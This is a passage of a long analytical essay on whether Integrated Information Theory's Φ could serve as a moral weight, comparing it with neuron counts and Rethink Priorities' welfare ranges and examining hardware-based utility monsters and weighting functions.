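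Barrett, Seth and colleagues think the theory's panpsychism is no reason to reject it. For people uncomfortable with panpsychism, they suggest calling very simple cases "proto-consciousness" and reserving "consciousness" for more complex structures. They think this could ease the ethical worries. I doubt it would help much, because if a bacterium can suffer slightly, renaming its experience doesn't make the suffering matter less.

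Their paper makes a more useful distinction between strong and weak IIT. Strong IIT is the claim that consciousness is identical to the structure the theory describes. Weak IIT is only the search for measures of brain activity that correlate with consciousness in particular settings. The PCI results fit weak IIT, and arguably the rival workspace theory too. But using Φ as a moral weight depends on strong IIT, because a measure that indicates consciousness in human patients may not measure how much consciousness a pig or a computer has.

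Even if strong IIT is right, Barrett and colleagues would supplement Φ with measures of variation and complexity. The extra measures help with cases like a large grid of inactive logic gates, whose Φ grows without limit as the grid gets bigger but whose experience would be an unchanging empty space. The grid would score low on both, which makes it less troubling for IIT. A moral weight, however, would need a rule for combining the measures. Multiplying Φ by variation over time would reduce the grid's weight to zero, but it would also discount a severe pain for being constant.

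### Measuring pain as well

Barrett and colleagues note that IIT so far includes no account of the capacity for suffering. PCI doesn't measure it either. People who are dreaming or under ketamine anaesthesia score above the cut-off because they are conscious, even though they are disconnected from their surroundings. A patient on ketamine might therefore have a high PCI and not feel an incision.

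Researchers could test whether PCI tracks how bad pain feels by applying the same painful heat to volunteers at several levels of sedation, measuring PCI each time, and asking them to rate the pain. If the ratings fell along with PCI, that would be useful evidence about welfare, but an unweighted sum would already count the milder pain as less bad. If PCI fell while the pain felt just as bad, that would be the case a Φ weight is meant to cover, but the recordings still couldn't show that the pain mattered less.

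## Phi compared with neuron counts and other measures

Nobody can measure a chicken's Φ, but charities and governments already have to decide how much to spend on chickens and how much on people. Those who want a number to guide them have mostly used quantities that researchers can estimate today. The simplest is an animal's neuron count. The most elaborate is a set of welfare ranges that Bob Fischer's team at Rethink Priorities built from evidence about animals' behaviour and bodies.

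### Counting neurons

Weighting by neuron count means multiplying an animal's welfare by the ratio of its neuron count to a human's. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken 220 million, so a chicken's weight is about 0.00256, and 391 chickens count for as much as one person.

Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* discusses several writers, including the philosopher William MacAskill and the blogger Scott Alexander, who have suggested using neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight, much as economists use income as a rough guide to how well off people are. None of them thinks that neurons matter in themselves.

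Shriver illustrates the method with a choice between raising the welfare of ten humans or of 5,000 chickens by two points on a ten-point scale. He calculates weighted gains of 20 for the humans and 12.82 for the chickens, which puts the humans first. But the chickens' gain should be 25.64 (5,000 × 2 × 0.002564), so weighting by neuron count puts the chickens first. The error doesn't affect his wider argument that neuron counts are a poor proxy when used alone.

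He grants neuron counts some advantages. Economists usually leave animals out of their calculations, and a small weight is very likely closer to the truth than zero. Neuron counts also match most people's ranking of familiar animals, with humans above chimpanzees, then dogs, chickens and fruit flies. But a ranking by cuteness would put chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimp, and nobody would take that as evidence that cuteness matters morally.

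It is doubtful that more neurons make an animal more intelligent, and also that more intelligent animals matter more, so intelligence is a weak defence of neuron counts as moral weights. Shriver says that researchers who compare intelligence across species don't agree that it correlates with neuron counts. Few people think a child's pain matters less than a cleverer adult's, and intelligence may even help an animal cope with distress.

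If more neurons produced stronger feelings, human brains should show some sign of it. One study found that people with a thicker cortex in a touch-processing area differed in their sensitivity to heat and cold, but people with chronic pain commonly have less tissue in the regions associated with pain. Shriver also describes a 2013 experiment in which an algorithm recognised physical pain from brain scans with over 90 per cent accuracy. It relied on places where activity fell during pain as well as where it rose, so the pattern of activity mattered, not just the amount.

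Shriver's thought experiment about redundant neurons helps compare neuron counts with Φ. In it, a chain of five extra neurons replaces one of the direct connections in a small network, and each extra neuron only passes the signal on. The network now has 62.5 per cent more neurons but still turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Shriver finds it implausible that its moral weight has also risen by 62.5 per cent.

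If signals in this network travel only one way, IIT avoids the problem, because φs is zero with or without the extra neurons. But it doesn't avoid the problem when signals travel in a loop. Lengthening the six-unit copying ring to eleven units raises its Φ from 8.60 to about 15.8 when every unit is off, although the new units only pass the signal on. A supporter of IIT can reply that experience depends on a system's internal causes and effects, so matching inputs and outputs don't guarantee matching experiences. Someone persuaded by Shriver's example will still want a better reason to care more about the longer ring.

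More neurons might also let an animal make finer distinctions between how good or bad things feel. Shriver discusses two accounts of the effect this would have, both from an unpublished draft by Henry Shevlin. On the "expansion" account, extra gradations push the best and worst feelings further apart. On the "compression" account, the extremes stay where they are and the scale between them gets finer, like adding millimetre marks to a ruler. Only expansion gives the animal a wider welfare range, and Shriver knows of no particular reason to prefer that account. The extra distinctions and relations that raise Φ might likewise widen the welfare range or only divide it more finely.

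### Brain mass and cortical neurons

Neuron counts leave out much of what affects how well a brain can process information, such as how many connections each neuron has, how fast signals travel and how often neurons can fire. Small brains can sustain more firing per gram. Shriver thinks a better measure would be how much information the relevant parts of a brain can process in a given time, but no one can measure that for a whole brain. He concludes that neuron counts should be one contributor among many, and Rethink Priorities likewise says they "cannot be dismissed entirely".

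Brain mass is easier to measure than neuron count but even cruder, because neurons differ in size between species. Weighting by brain mass gives an elephant two to three times a human's moral weight and some whales four to six times. Dividing brain mass by body size creates other odd results, such as ranking shrews near the top.

Counting only neurons in the cerebral cortex fits intuitions about mammals better. Alexander estimates that a cow has six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken, and says that most people value a cow about ten times as much. Chickens don't have a layered cortex like a cow's, so such figures use the corresponding part of the bird's brain. Bees and octopuses have no cortex, and giving them a weight of zero for that reason would assume without argument that other kinds of brain can't support feelings.

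### Scoring what animals can do

Fischer's team estimated how intense an animal's best and worst feelings can get, relative to a human's. They assumed that welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Their figures are therefore welfare ranges, which belong in the uᵢ of the weighted total rather than in f(Φᵢ).

There is no direct measure of how intense a chicken's pain is, so the team began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. If feelings help animals learn or choose between options, for example, then how an animal learns and chooses may be a clue to its range. Reviewers searched the literature on 11 farmed species for evidence of more than 90 traits. One was reversal learning, which means switching to a new response when the old one stops bringing a reward. They rated each species on each trait from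 "likely no" to "likely yes", or marked it "unknown".

Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned these judgements into numbers:

1. Each judgement stands for a range of probabilities. "Lean yes", for instance, means between 0.5 and 0.75, while "unknown" counts as zero.
2. A program picks a probability from that range, then decides at random whether the animal has the trait. It does this 10,000 times for every trait and species.
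3. In each run, the program adds up the animal's traits. Those that the team was confident about count five times as much as the others.
4. It puts the total through a formula and divides the result by the score of a human, assumed to have every trait.
5. It adjusts for the chance, which the team put at 28 per cent, that flicker-fusion rates affect how much welfare an animal has per second.
6. It multiplies the result by the probability that the animal is sentient.

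The formula in the fourth step makes a large difference. Suppose an animal scores 60 and a human 100. A model that uses the scores as they are gives the animal a range of 0.6, while one that cubes them gives 0.216. Another model divides traits related to feeling by traits related to cognition, so an animal with many feeling traits and few cognitive ones can have a larger range than a human. The team gave eight models equal weight and added a ninth, in which an animal's range is its neuron count divided by a human's.

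Rethink Priorities published these estimates, with a human's range set at 1:

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The intervals are very wide. The chicken's lower figure is close to the ratio of its neuron count to a human's because the neuron model makes up a ninth of the mixture, which is enough to determine the bottom 5 per cent. The intervals cover only uncertainty within the method, not the possibility that the whole approach is wrong.

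The median of 0.332 compares the intensity of chickens' and humans' feelings at a moment, adjusted downward for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It doesn't account for how long each lives, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

The medians also depend on which animals scientists have studied. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that many of the least-studied traits are emotional ones, and that less is known about most invertebrates than about land vertebrates. Counting unknown traits as absent therefore lowers some scores only because research is lacking. Each trait also counts as either present or absent, so parental care scores the same in a chicken as in a human if both have it. The team found it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon (0.071 against 0.056), but saw no principled way to correct the result.

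Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders. It has a credence of 0.65 in its broader conclusion that humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of one another, assuming the animals are sentient and welfare consists of pleasure and pain. Fischer's team later turned the project into an Oxford University Press book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the basic method hasn't changed and stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. The published figures had not changed as of August 2026.

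### The same five cases

The table below applies each measure to the human cerebellum and four whole systems. Each figure is a ratio to the whole-human value on that measure, and the welfare ranges are medians.

| Case | Neurons | Cortical neurons | Brain mass | Welfare range | Φ according to IIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | 0.8 | 0 | about 0.1 | No separate figure | Very low (conjecture, with some clinical support) |
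| Elephant | 3 | about a third | 2–3 | No estimate | Unknown; the cerebellum adds little (conjecture) |
| Honeybee | about 0.00001 | 0 | below 0.000001 | 0.071 | Unknown; probably above zero (conjecture) |
| Octopus | about 0.006 | 0 | below 0.01 | 0.213 | Unknown; perhaps several subjects (conjecture) |
| Digital computer | 0, unless other parts count | 0 | 0 | Method doesn't apply | Many tiny complexes, each very low (conjecture for real machines) |

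Neuron counts and IIT disagree most sharply about the cerebellum. It contains four-fifths of a person's neurons, so weighting by neuron count implies that a toothache matters only a fifth as much in a patient who has lost it. That would be very strange, since such patients still seem fully conscious. IIT's explanation for why the cerebellum matters so little is that it breaks up into many small complexes, but this is still a conjecture, and other theories of consciousness can also explain it.

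An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Its cortex has roughly 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human cortex. If IIT is right about the cerebellum, the elephant's extra neurons add little to its Φ. Even so, a human may not have more Φ than an elephant, because 5.6 billion well-connected neurons could in principle support far more structure than 16 billion poorly connected ones.

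This applies even more to the bee, which has only about a million neurons and so gets almost no weight by neuron count. But the maximum possible Φ is already astronomically large for a system of a few hundred units, so a bee's small brain doesn't by itself imply a low Φ.

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms, which can carry out some movements without instructions from the brain. The neurons' location doesn't affect a neuron count, but under IIT it could change the number of subjects. If the links between the brain and the arms are weak, the brain may have a higher φs than the whole nervous system, and each arm may then contain a complex of its own. There could then be as many as nine subjects, or more if an arm contains more than one complex. If the links are strong enough, there is only one subject. Fischer's team didn't have to settle how many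 subjects an octopus contains, because they scored it as a single animal, mostly by what it can do.

A computer has no neurons, so weighting it by neuron count requires deciding what to count instead. The largest processors have more transistors than a human brain has neurons, and a program could simulate as many neurons as its memory allows. Shriver notes that the approach might in principle extend to artificial intelligence if the count merely stands for information-processing capacity, but he leaves the question aside. The welfare ranges don't extend to computers in any obvious way, because they rest on what feelings do for evolved animals. In 2025 Rethink Priorities developed a separate framework, the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally.

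For IIT only the circuits count, so a computer running a perfect simulation of an elephant would have the Φ of its chips.

### Why the measures come apart

Neuron counts add up across parts, so two groups of neurons have the same total whether they are densely connected, joined by a few fibres or in different animals. Φ can change completely when only the connections differ, as it did between the six-unit ring and lattice.

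The measures also grow differently. Doubling the number of neurons doubles a weight based on neuron count. It changes a trait score only if the animal gains a new ability. In the simplest trait models, an animal cannot score above a human, who already has every trait, though the flicker-fusion adjustment can still push it higher. Each added unit more than squares the upper limit on Φ.

The published median welfare ranges are much closer to equal across species than to proportional to neuron count. A chicken has 0.256 per cent of a human's neurons and 33 per cent of a human's welfare range, which is the neuron ratio raised to the power 0.18. The exponent is about 0.23 for the bee and about 0.30 for the octopus. At these exponents, ten times as many neurons would mean only 1.5 to 2 times the welfare range. Fischer's team didn't assume any such rule, and three animals are too few to establish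 one.

### One person or a thousand hens

Suppose a fund can afford only one of two projects. The first gives one person an extra year of life in full health, which economists count as averting one disability-adjusted life year (DALY). The second moves 1,000 hens from conventional cages to a cage-free barn for a year.

In an example from Rethink Priorities, the average caged hen is halfway down the negative part of her welfare range, and the average cage-free hen is a quarter of the way down. Moving a hen from a cage to cage-free housing therefore improves her welfare by a quarter of that negative part. The team also assumes that the negative and positive parts are equally large in every species. If a hen's range were as wide as a human's, each hen would gain 0.25 DALYs, and 1,000 hens would gain 250.

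The weights scale this figure down. The steep function, which is invented, doubles the weight with every extra 100 million neurons, and it rises far more slowly than the upper limit on Φ.

| Weight for a hen | Value of helping 1,000 hens, in DALYs | Hens needed to match one person | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a human's | 250 | 4 | Hens |
| Neuron count | 0.64 | about 1,560 | Person |
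| Welfare range, median | 83 | 12 | Hens |
| Welfare range, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.5 to 217 | 2,000 to 5 | Depends |
| Steep function | about 10^-256 | about 7 × 10^258 | Person |

Neuron counts and the steep function favour the same project, but under neuron counts the fund should switch to the hens if it can reach 1,600 of them instead of 1,000. Under the steep function, it would have to reach more hens than could be made from all the atoms in the observable universe, so the cost of helping each one is irrelevant.

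A defender of a Φ weight in the strict sense would apply it in addition to the welfare ranges. In this case, doing so would multiply an already negligible number by about a third.

The table also shows how much the result depends on whether a measure is treated as a welfare range or a moral weight. Someone who thinks hens have narrower welfare ranges because they have fewer neurons, and then also multiplies by the neuron ratio, counts the same neurons twice and would need more than 600,000 hens to match one person.

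### Neuron count as a stand-in for Φ

Since Φ can't be calculated for real brains, a supporter of IIT might estimate it from neuron counts. Economists often use imperfect proxies, and a bigger brain can contain a bigger complex.

A useful proxy for Φ should at least rank clear cases correctly, and neuron counts fail on the case that IIT's supporters cite most often. The cerebellum has over four times as many neurons as the cortex, but according to IIT it should have far less Φ. Neuron counts also don't change during dreamless sleep or anaesthesia, when Φ is supposed to drop sharply. The perturbational complexity index does follow those changes, though it isn't an estimate of Φ either.

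One could count only the neurons in the part of the brain most likely to form the main complex, which for humans IIT's supporters would say is the back and centre of the cortex. This avoids the problems raised by the cerebellum and the elephant, and among mammals with similar wiring, a larger cortex may well tend to have a higher Φ. But the proxy then depends on IIT's conjecture about where consciousness is, and it offers no way to choose which neurons to count in a bee or an octopus arm. Single neurons may also be the wrong units to count, since IIT allows a group of neurons to act as one unit.

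Even a proxy that ranked species correctly wouldn't supply the ratios that a moral weight needs. Suppose weight doubles with every extra ten billion neurons. One person then counts for as much as 382 chickens, which is almost the same as the figure from a plain neuron count. Comparing people with chickens therefore couldn't show which rule was correct. But an elephant counts for as much as three people by plain neuron count and 140,000 people under the doubling rule.

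## Large hardware as a utility monster

Body size limits an animal's brain, but engineers can keep adding parts to a machine. If moral weight rises with Φ, someone could in principle build a single machine whose welfare counts for more than everyone else's combined. Philosophers have debated an imaginary being of this kind, the utility monster, since the 1970s.

### Nozick's monster and Parfit's reply

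Utilitarians think we should do whatever produces the greatest total welfare. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected with the example of a utility monster, which gains far more from whatever people give it than they lose. Utilitarians would have to give it their food, their homes and eventually their lives. Maximising total welfare usually favours sharing, because a second dinner does much less for an ordinary person than the first, but the monster's benefit from each extra dinner never declines.

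Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can't imagine the monster's life, even dimly. To deserve everything humanity has, it would need a life millions of times more worth living than that of the luckiest person we know. The gap between its life and ours might be like the gap between ours and an oyster's. Parfit suggested that if we could picture such a life, we might be less sure that the monster should be denied what we have.

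He then described another monster that is easy to imagine, a population whose lives are barely worth living. If it is large enough, its total welfare can exceed that of a smaller population of flourishing people, because the total comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of any one of them.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that computers could make something like Nozick's monster possible. They call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare a super-beneficiary, and they list several routes to creating one:

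- A digital mind could copy itself as fast as hardware became available.
- It might cost much less to support than a person.
- It could run thousands of times faster, and so fit more experience into each year.
- Its designers could make it happy nearly all the time, or capable of more intense pleasure than any human.
- It could have very strong desires, or desires that are cheap to satisfy.
- It could have more knowledge, achievement or friendship, if these are good in themselves.
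- It could simply be a much bigger mind.

The last route raises the question of whether welfare grows faster or more slowly than cost as a mind gets bigger. A given budget produces the most welfare in a few giant minds if welfare grows faster than cost, and in vast numbers of tiny ones if it grows more slowly.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, which have a higher moral status than humans. A super-patient's interests count for more than ours even if its welfare is no higher.

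### A monster with mild pleasures

A weight based on Φ would turn a large, highly integrated machine into a super-patient. Even if its pleasure were no more intense than a person's enjoyment of a cup of tea, that pleasure would count for an enormous amount because the rest of the machine's experience had so much structure.

Parfit's reply doesn't help here, because a faintly pleasant experience is easy to imagine. A defender could answer that we still can't imagine how much a gigantic experience contains, so we shouldn't trust our reaction to it. But if the extra structure makes the pleasure better for the machine, that improvement belongs in the welfare figure, and the machine is Nozick's monster again. If it doesn't, our failure to imagine the structure isn't evidence of how much the pleasure matters.

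### Why ordinary computers don't qualify

The largest computers have almost no claim to moral weight under IIT, although they are the most obvious candidates for a utility monster. Findlay and colleagues compared a four-unit network of logic gates with a 117-unit computer that simulates it perfectly. The computer included registers for data and for the program, a clock, and a multiplexer that combined the data with the program. It needed eight steps to simulate each step of the network.

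The four-unit network was a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole had a φs of zero and broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers programmed the computer to simulate a second four-unit network with a very different structure, the computer's own structure hardly changed.

According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, conventional computers have low Phi partly because they send signals through a few central bottlenecks. One-way connections also lower Phi. For example, a typical clock drives the rest of a machine, but nothing in the program drives the clock.

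*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) asks why a conventional computer wouldn't have some Φ, given that IIT keeps whichever subsystem and level of description has the highest Φ. It does have some, since each of the 24 complexes has a little. Findlay and colleagues also tried grouping components into larger units, but this didn't reproduce the network's structure either.

Tononi and Boly say the result holds for computers of any size. A bigger machine would have more small complexes, but no large one. Under proportional weights, the 24 complexes have a combined weight of at most 144, about an eightieth of the weight of the six-unit lattice described earlier. If a machine with 100 billion units split into complexes in the same proportions, its total weight would be at most about 120 billion.

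Tononi and Boly point out that a typical large language model is purely feed-forward, so its φs would be zero even if its artificial neurons were physical parts rather than software.

Functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on what a system does, reject this approach, so they have no reason to use Φ as a moral weight. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls IIT a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism.

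### Hardware built more like a brain

IIT doesn't require consciousness to be biological. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met all the postulates and had a causal structure very similar to ours.

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the organisation of nervous systems, come closest to this among existing hardware. They process many signals in parallel and store information near the circuits that use it, so they may lack the bottlenecks that break up a conventional computer. But a chip described as neuromorphic does not necessarily avoid them. In Intel's Loihi, for example, each digital circuit computes many neurons in turn, which could reintroduce the bottlenecks. The BrainScaleS system, by contrast, has separate analogue circuits for its neurons.

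Nobody appears to have published a Φ value, or even a φs value, for a real neuromorphic chip. As a first step, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness* proposes modeling such a machine, programming it to imitate a small known system, and looking for a large complex. The machine might have no significant structure, a rich structure unrelated to that of the system it imitates, or a rich structure that resembles it. Either kind of rich structure would make the machine a candidate for a high weight.

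Engineers know how their chips work, so they could write down the transition probabilities without the experiments that a brain would require. Finding the complex would still be extremely hard. Researchers can analyse a conventional computer fairly efficiently because its bottlenecks allow shortcuts in the calculation. A densely connected chip offers no such shortcuts, so the machines most likely to have a high Φ are also the hardest to analyse.

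Tononi and Boly mention another candidate, brain organoids, which are clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Organoids engineered to copy the wiring at the back and centre of the human cortex might become highly conscious without senses, movement or intelligent behaviour.

### Large, simple and useless machines

A machine doesn't have to be brain-like or useful to have a high Φ. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson described a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of numbers, over and over. He chose a table that makes every part of the output depend as much as possible on every part of the input. He calculated that with about 10^14 numbers in the list, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

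No real logic gate connects to trillions of others, so Aaronson proposed using an expander graph for such a system. Each gate in an expander has only a few connections, but every group of gates, up to a certain size, connects to noticeably more gates than it contains. Influence therefore spreads quickly through the whole network. Large expanders are hard to build because the wires take up so much space.

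Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi said the same even of a flat square grid of exclusive-or (XOR) gates, each connected to its neighbours. An XOR gate comes on when an odd number of its inputs are on. Such a grid is much easier to build than an expander. Pruss (2024) notes in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that even an unchanging grid can have integrated information proportional to the square root of its number of gates.

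Tononi's main argument for the grid starts from what it is like to stare at a blank wall. Even this seemingly empty experience includes a huge number of places, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. He thinks creating this experience of space takes a grid of connected elements. Tononi and Boly add that interfering with the grid-like areas of the cortex can change or abolish this experience.

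Aaronson replied that knowing what a wall looks like is no evidence that it feels like anything to be one. He also compared IIT to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. We would throw the thermometer away, because part of what we mean by "hotter" is that boiling water is hotter than ice. He later explained that he doesn't mind a theory that gives a grid some consciousness, but objects to one that gives it vastly more than a person. That difference in amount is also what matters for whether a grid would be a utility monster.

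Their exchange was about older versions of Φ, not the sum over distinctions and relations that version 4.0 calls Φ. Aaronson used a simplified form of an early definition, which measured how much the two halves of a system influence each other across its weakest division. Tononi complained that this wasn't version 3.0, the latest at the time, but his reply didn't depend on the difference.

*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) gives a proof for version 4.0. It considers a ring of XOR gates in which each gate takes input from itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. If the ring has at least eight gates and their number isn't a multiple of three, the whole ring is a complex in every state. When all the gates are on, its Φ is more than 26 million for 20 gates and more than 1.8 × 10^46 for 40. Each gate then has three inputs that are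 on, which keeps it on, so the ring stays in that state permanently.

This ring of forty gates would cost almost nothing to build, yet it would have over 10^35 times the combined Φ of all the small complexes in the 100-billion-unit computer imagined above.

The table shows how a planner should use a fixed supply of gates under proportional weights, if every separate system has the same welfare.

| Design | Version of Φ | Growth of Φ with n gates | Best use of the gates |
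|---|---|---|---|
| Line of XOR gates | Aaronson's simplified version | Stays small | Many short lines |
| Square grid | Aaronson's simplified version | As √n | Many small grids |
| Expander graph | Aaronson's simplified version | Roughly as n | Makes little difference |
| Mayeux's ring | 4.0 | At least as 2^(cn²), for some constant c | Probably one large ring |

Under the older measure, 10,000 gates in one square grid have a Φ of roughly 100, but the same gates split into a hundred separate grids have a total Φ of roughly 1,000. For grids, summing therefore favors something like Parfit's huge population under the older measure, but a single giant system under version 4.0. Shulman and Bostrom asked the same question about size, except that here a larger machine has more moral weight rather than more welfare.

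Mayeux's result is not enough to conclude that a hobbyist with 40 gates could outweigh humanity. His units are abstract, whereas a real gate consists of smaller parts, so applying IIT would require comparing the ring with every finer and coarser description of the same circuit. His gates also never make mistakes, but Tononi and Boly now require every elementary unit to have some chance of ending up in either of its states. The result would therefore need to be extended to slightly unreliable gates.

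A person's Φ is also unknown. If it were 10^1,000,000, extending Mayeux's figures suggests that a ring of about 6,000 gates would exceed it. But as units are added, the upper bound on Φ grows far faster than the minimum Φ that Mayeux proved for his ring. If a person's brain contained a complex of 1,000 units with Φ near the upper bound, a ring might need more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe to match it. An engineer would then have to use a design whose Φ grows as fast as the bound.

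### What a high Φ would entitle a machine to

What people owe a machine with a high Φ depends on the moral rule they use.

In this example, a typical person has a Φ of 1 and a machine has a Φ of 10^15. To keep the machine running, the welfare of eight billion people must fall from +5 to −5 each, a total loss of 80 billion. The next table shows the machine's contribution under two rules. The first multiplies welfare by Φ, and the second counts each unit of Φ as one unit of value and then adds unweighted welfare.

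| How the machine feels | Welfare multiplied by Φ | Φ valuable in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Neither good nor bad | 0 | 10^15 |
| Faintly pleased (+0.0001) | +100 billion | about 10^15 |
| Faintly uncomfortable (−0.0001) | −100 billion | about 10^15 |

If welfare consists of pleasure and pain, multiplying it by Φ doesn't make a system a utility monster just because its Φ is high. If a blank grid experiences only empty space, it probably has no welfare to multiply, and so no moral claim on anyone.

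If consciousness is valuable in itself, people should give up everything to build and enlarge such machines, whether or not the machines enjoy it, and no amount of hardware would be enough.

With the multiplier, even a slight pleasure in the machine can outweigh what people lose. A pleasure of 0.0001 counts as 100 billion, more than people's loss of 80 billion. If pleasure comes from a small, densely connected group of units, as Grasso, Hendren and Tononi conjecture about pain, an engineer might be able to attach one such group to a huge blank grid. The group's slight pleasure would hardly count on its own, but it could outweigh the interests of everyone alive once the group and the grid formed a single complex, even though it would feel no better than before.

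Enlarging the grid again would increase the claim further. The machine only needs more gates for this, whereas Nozick's monster must keep getting more enjoyment out of what it takes.

### Reasons to build one

A rule that weighted welfare by Φ would give people a reason to build large, otherwise useless grids, which they have little reason to build now. A philanthropist who accepted the rule might decide that building a slightly contented machine would do more good than funding any hospital. A company could also build a machine and demand public money on its behalf. If the machine had no way to communicate, only its owner would speak for it.

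Engineers might also build one by accident. Tononi and Boly suggest that evolution favoured integrated brains because they fit more functions into the same number of units, saving energy, wiring and time. Chip designers want the same savings, so if the suggestion is right, some may arrive at highly integrated hardware without caring about consciousness.

A company could also use the rule to lower a machine's moral weight. If people began to ask whether its neuromorphic machine deserved better treatment, the company could move the same functions to a conventional computer, which would behave identically but have almost no weight. According to IIT, this would remove a real subject rather than hide one. Still, a rule that depends on wiring gives companies an unusually easy way to choose how much they owe their machines.

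*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness* asks what would happen if many conscious machines needed protection while physical and economic resources were limited. Weighting by Φ could ease the problem if most of the machines had a low Φ, because their interests would then count for little. But it would make the problem much worse if even one machine had a very high Φ and some capacity for pleasure or pain.

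### The same machine in discomfort

The machine's faint discomfort matters as much as its faint pleasure. In the example above, a welfare of −0.0001 lowers the weighted total by 100 billion, so it would be better for all eight billion people to lose 10 units of welfare each than for the machine to remain slightly uncomfortable.

Switching the grid off would usually be easier, but someone would first have to know that it was uncomfortable. A silent grid can't report discomfort, and IIT has no tested account of which structures feel good and which feel bad. An engineer trying to add a small group of units that felt pleasant might add one that felt unpleasant.

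A faint pleasure and an equally faint discomfort would cancel out in expectation only if they were almost exactly equally likely. If the machine had 10^20 times a person's Φ, its feeling would be worth 10^16 in either direction. A planner who thought discomfort just 0.001 percentage points more likely than pleasure would then expect a loss of 100 billion from running it. Under the rule, a planner who thought pleasure more likely by the same margin should run the machine even if eight billion people had to suffer for it.

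## Rules that limit the weight, and what each costs

If weights are proportional to Φ, a large machine in faint discomfort could count for more than everyone alive. Someone who finds this absurd can give up Φ as a moral weight, or keep it and choose a weighting function that rises more slowly. IIT doesn't determine which function to use, so people have to judge each one by its results.

### Five rules and three beings

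Suppose an insect-like being has a complex of 4 units, a human-like being has one of 6, and a machine-like being has one of 10. Suppose also that each has a Φ of 2^(2^N), where N is the number of units, which is roughly how the upper bound on Φ grows. Real insects and people presumably have far more units, but small numbers keep the arithmetic readable. Here are five possible rules:

- Linear: f(Φ) = Φ.
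- Logarithmic: f(Φ) = log₂(1 + Φ).
- Twice logarithmic: f(Φ) = log₂(1 + log₂(1 + Φ)).
- Capped: f(Φ) = Φ up to some level C, and C for anything higher.
- Threshold: f(Φ) = 1 if Φ is at least T, and 0 otherwise.

Adding 1 inside the logarithms keeps the weights from going negative. The weight in earlier examples, 1 + log₁₀ Φ, is negative when Φ is below 0.1, so the suffering of a being with a Φ that low would raise the total.

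In the table, C is the human-like being's Φ and T is a trillion. The human-like being's weight is set to 1 under every rule.

| Rule | Insect-like (Φ = 65,536) | Human-like (Φ ≈ 1.8 × 10^19) | Machine-like (Φ ≈ 1.8 × 10^308) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 × 10^-15 | 1 | 10^289 |
| Logarithmic | 0.25 | 1 | 16 |
| Twice logarithmic | 0.68 | 1 | 1.66 |
| Capped | 4 × 10^-15 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 |

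A logarithm shrinks the person's advantage over the insect as well as the machine's advantage over the person. One human-like being counts for as much as 280 trillion insect-like ones under the linear rule, four under one logarithm and about one and a half under two. Many people want a Φ weight because it would stop huge numbers of tiny minds from dominating the total, and the logarithmic rules give up most of that benefit.

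### What a second logarithm leaves

One logarithm looks moderate in the table only because the beings are so small. If Φ = 2^(2^N), then

log₂ Φ = 2^N,

so the weight still doubles with every extra unit. A complex of 310 units would count for 1,024 times as much as one of 300. Taking the logarithm again gives

log₂(log₂ Φ) = N,

which is simply the number of units in the complex.

The upper bound on Φ also contains a factor of N², but this barely changes either logarithm. For ten units, it raises the first logarithm from 1,024 to about 1,031 and the second from 10 to about 10.01. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi plot the growth of relations on an axis that applies a logarithm twice, so 2^(2^N) appears as a straight line.

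Wiring also affects the weight much less. Limiting each distinction's cause and effect to its own units divides the ten-unit bound on Φ by roughly 2^512 but lowers the weight only from 10 to 9.

The twice-logarithmic rule also keeps large errors in Φ from changing the weights much, which is useful when nobody can measure Φ. Overestimating the human-like being's Φ by a factor of a trillion would raise its weight by only 11 per cent.

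But if brains are near the ceiling, there is little reason to calculate Φ. One could use φs to find the complex and then count its units. If the units are neurons, this is the neuron count for the main complex considered earlier, and it doesn't explain why having more neurons should make an equally bad pain matter more.

Systems far below the ceiling get less weight than their number of units. The six-unit lattice described earlier has a twice-logarithmic weight of about 3.9, and the six-unit ring with one unit on has about 2.0. Φ therefore still affects the weight, but the lattice now gets about twice the ring's weight, down from 1,500 times.

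A second logarithm doesn't rule out a utility monster either. If a person's complex had 10 billion units and a machine's had 10^20, and both were near the ceiling, the machine would count for as much as 10 billion people. It would need far more hardware than under the linear rule.

### Where to put a cap or a threshold

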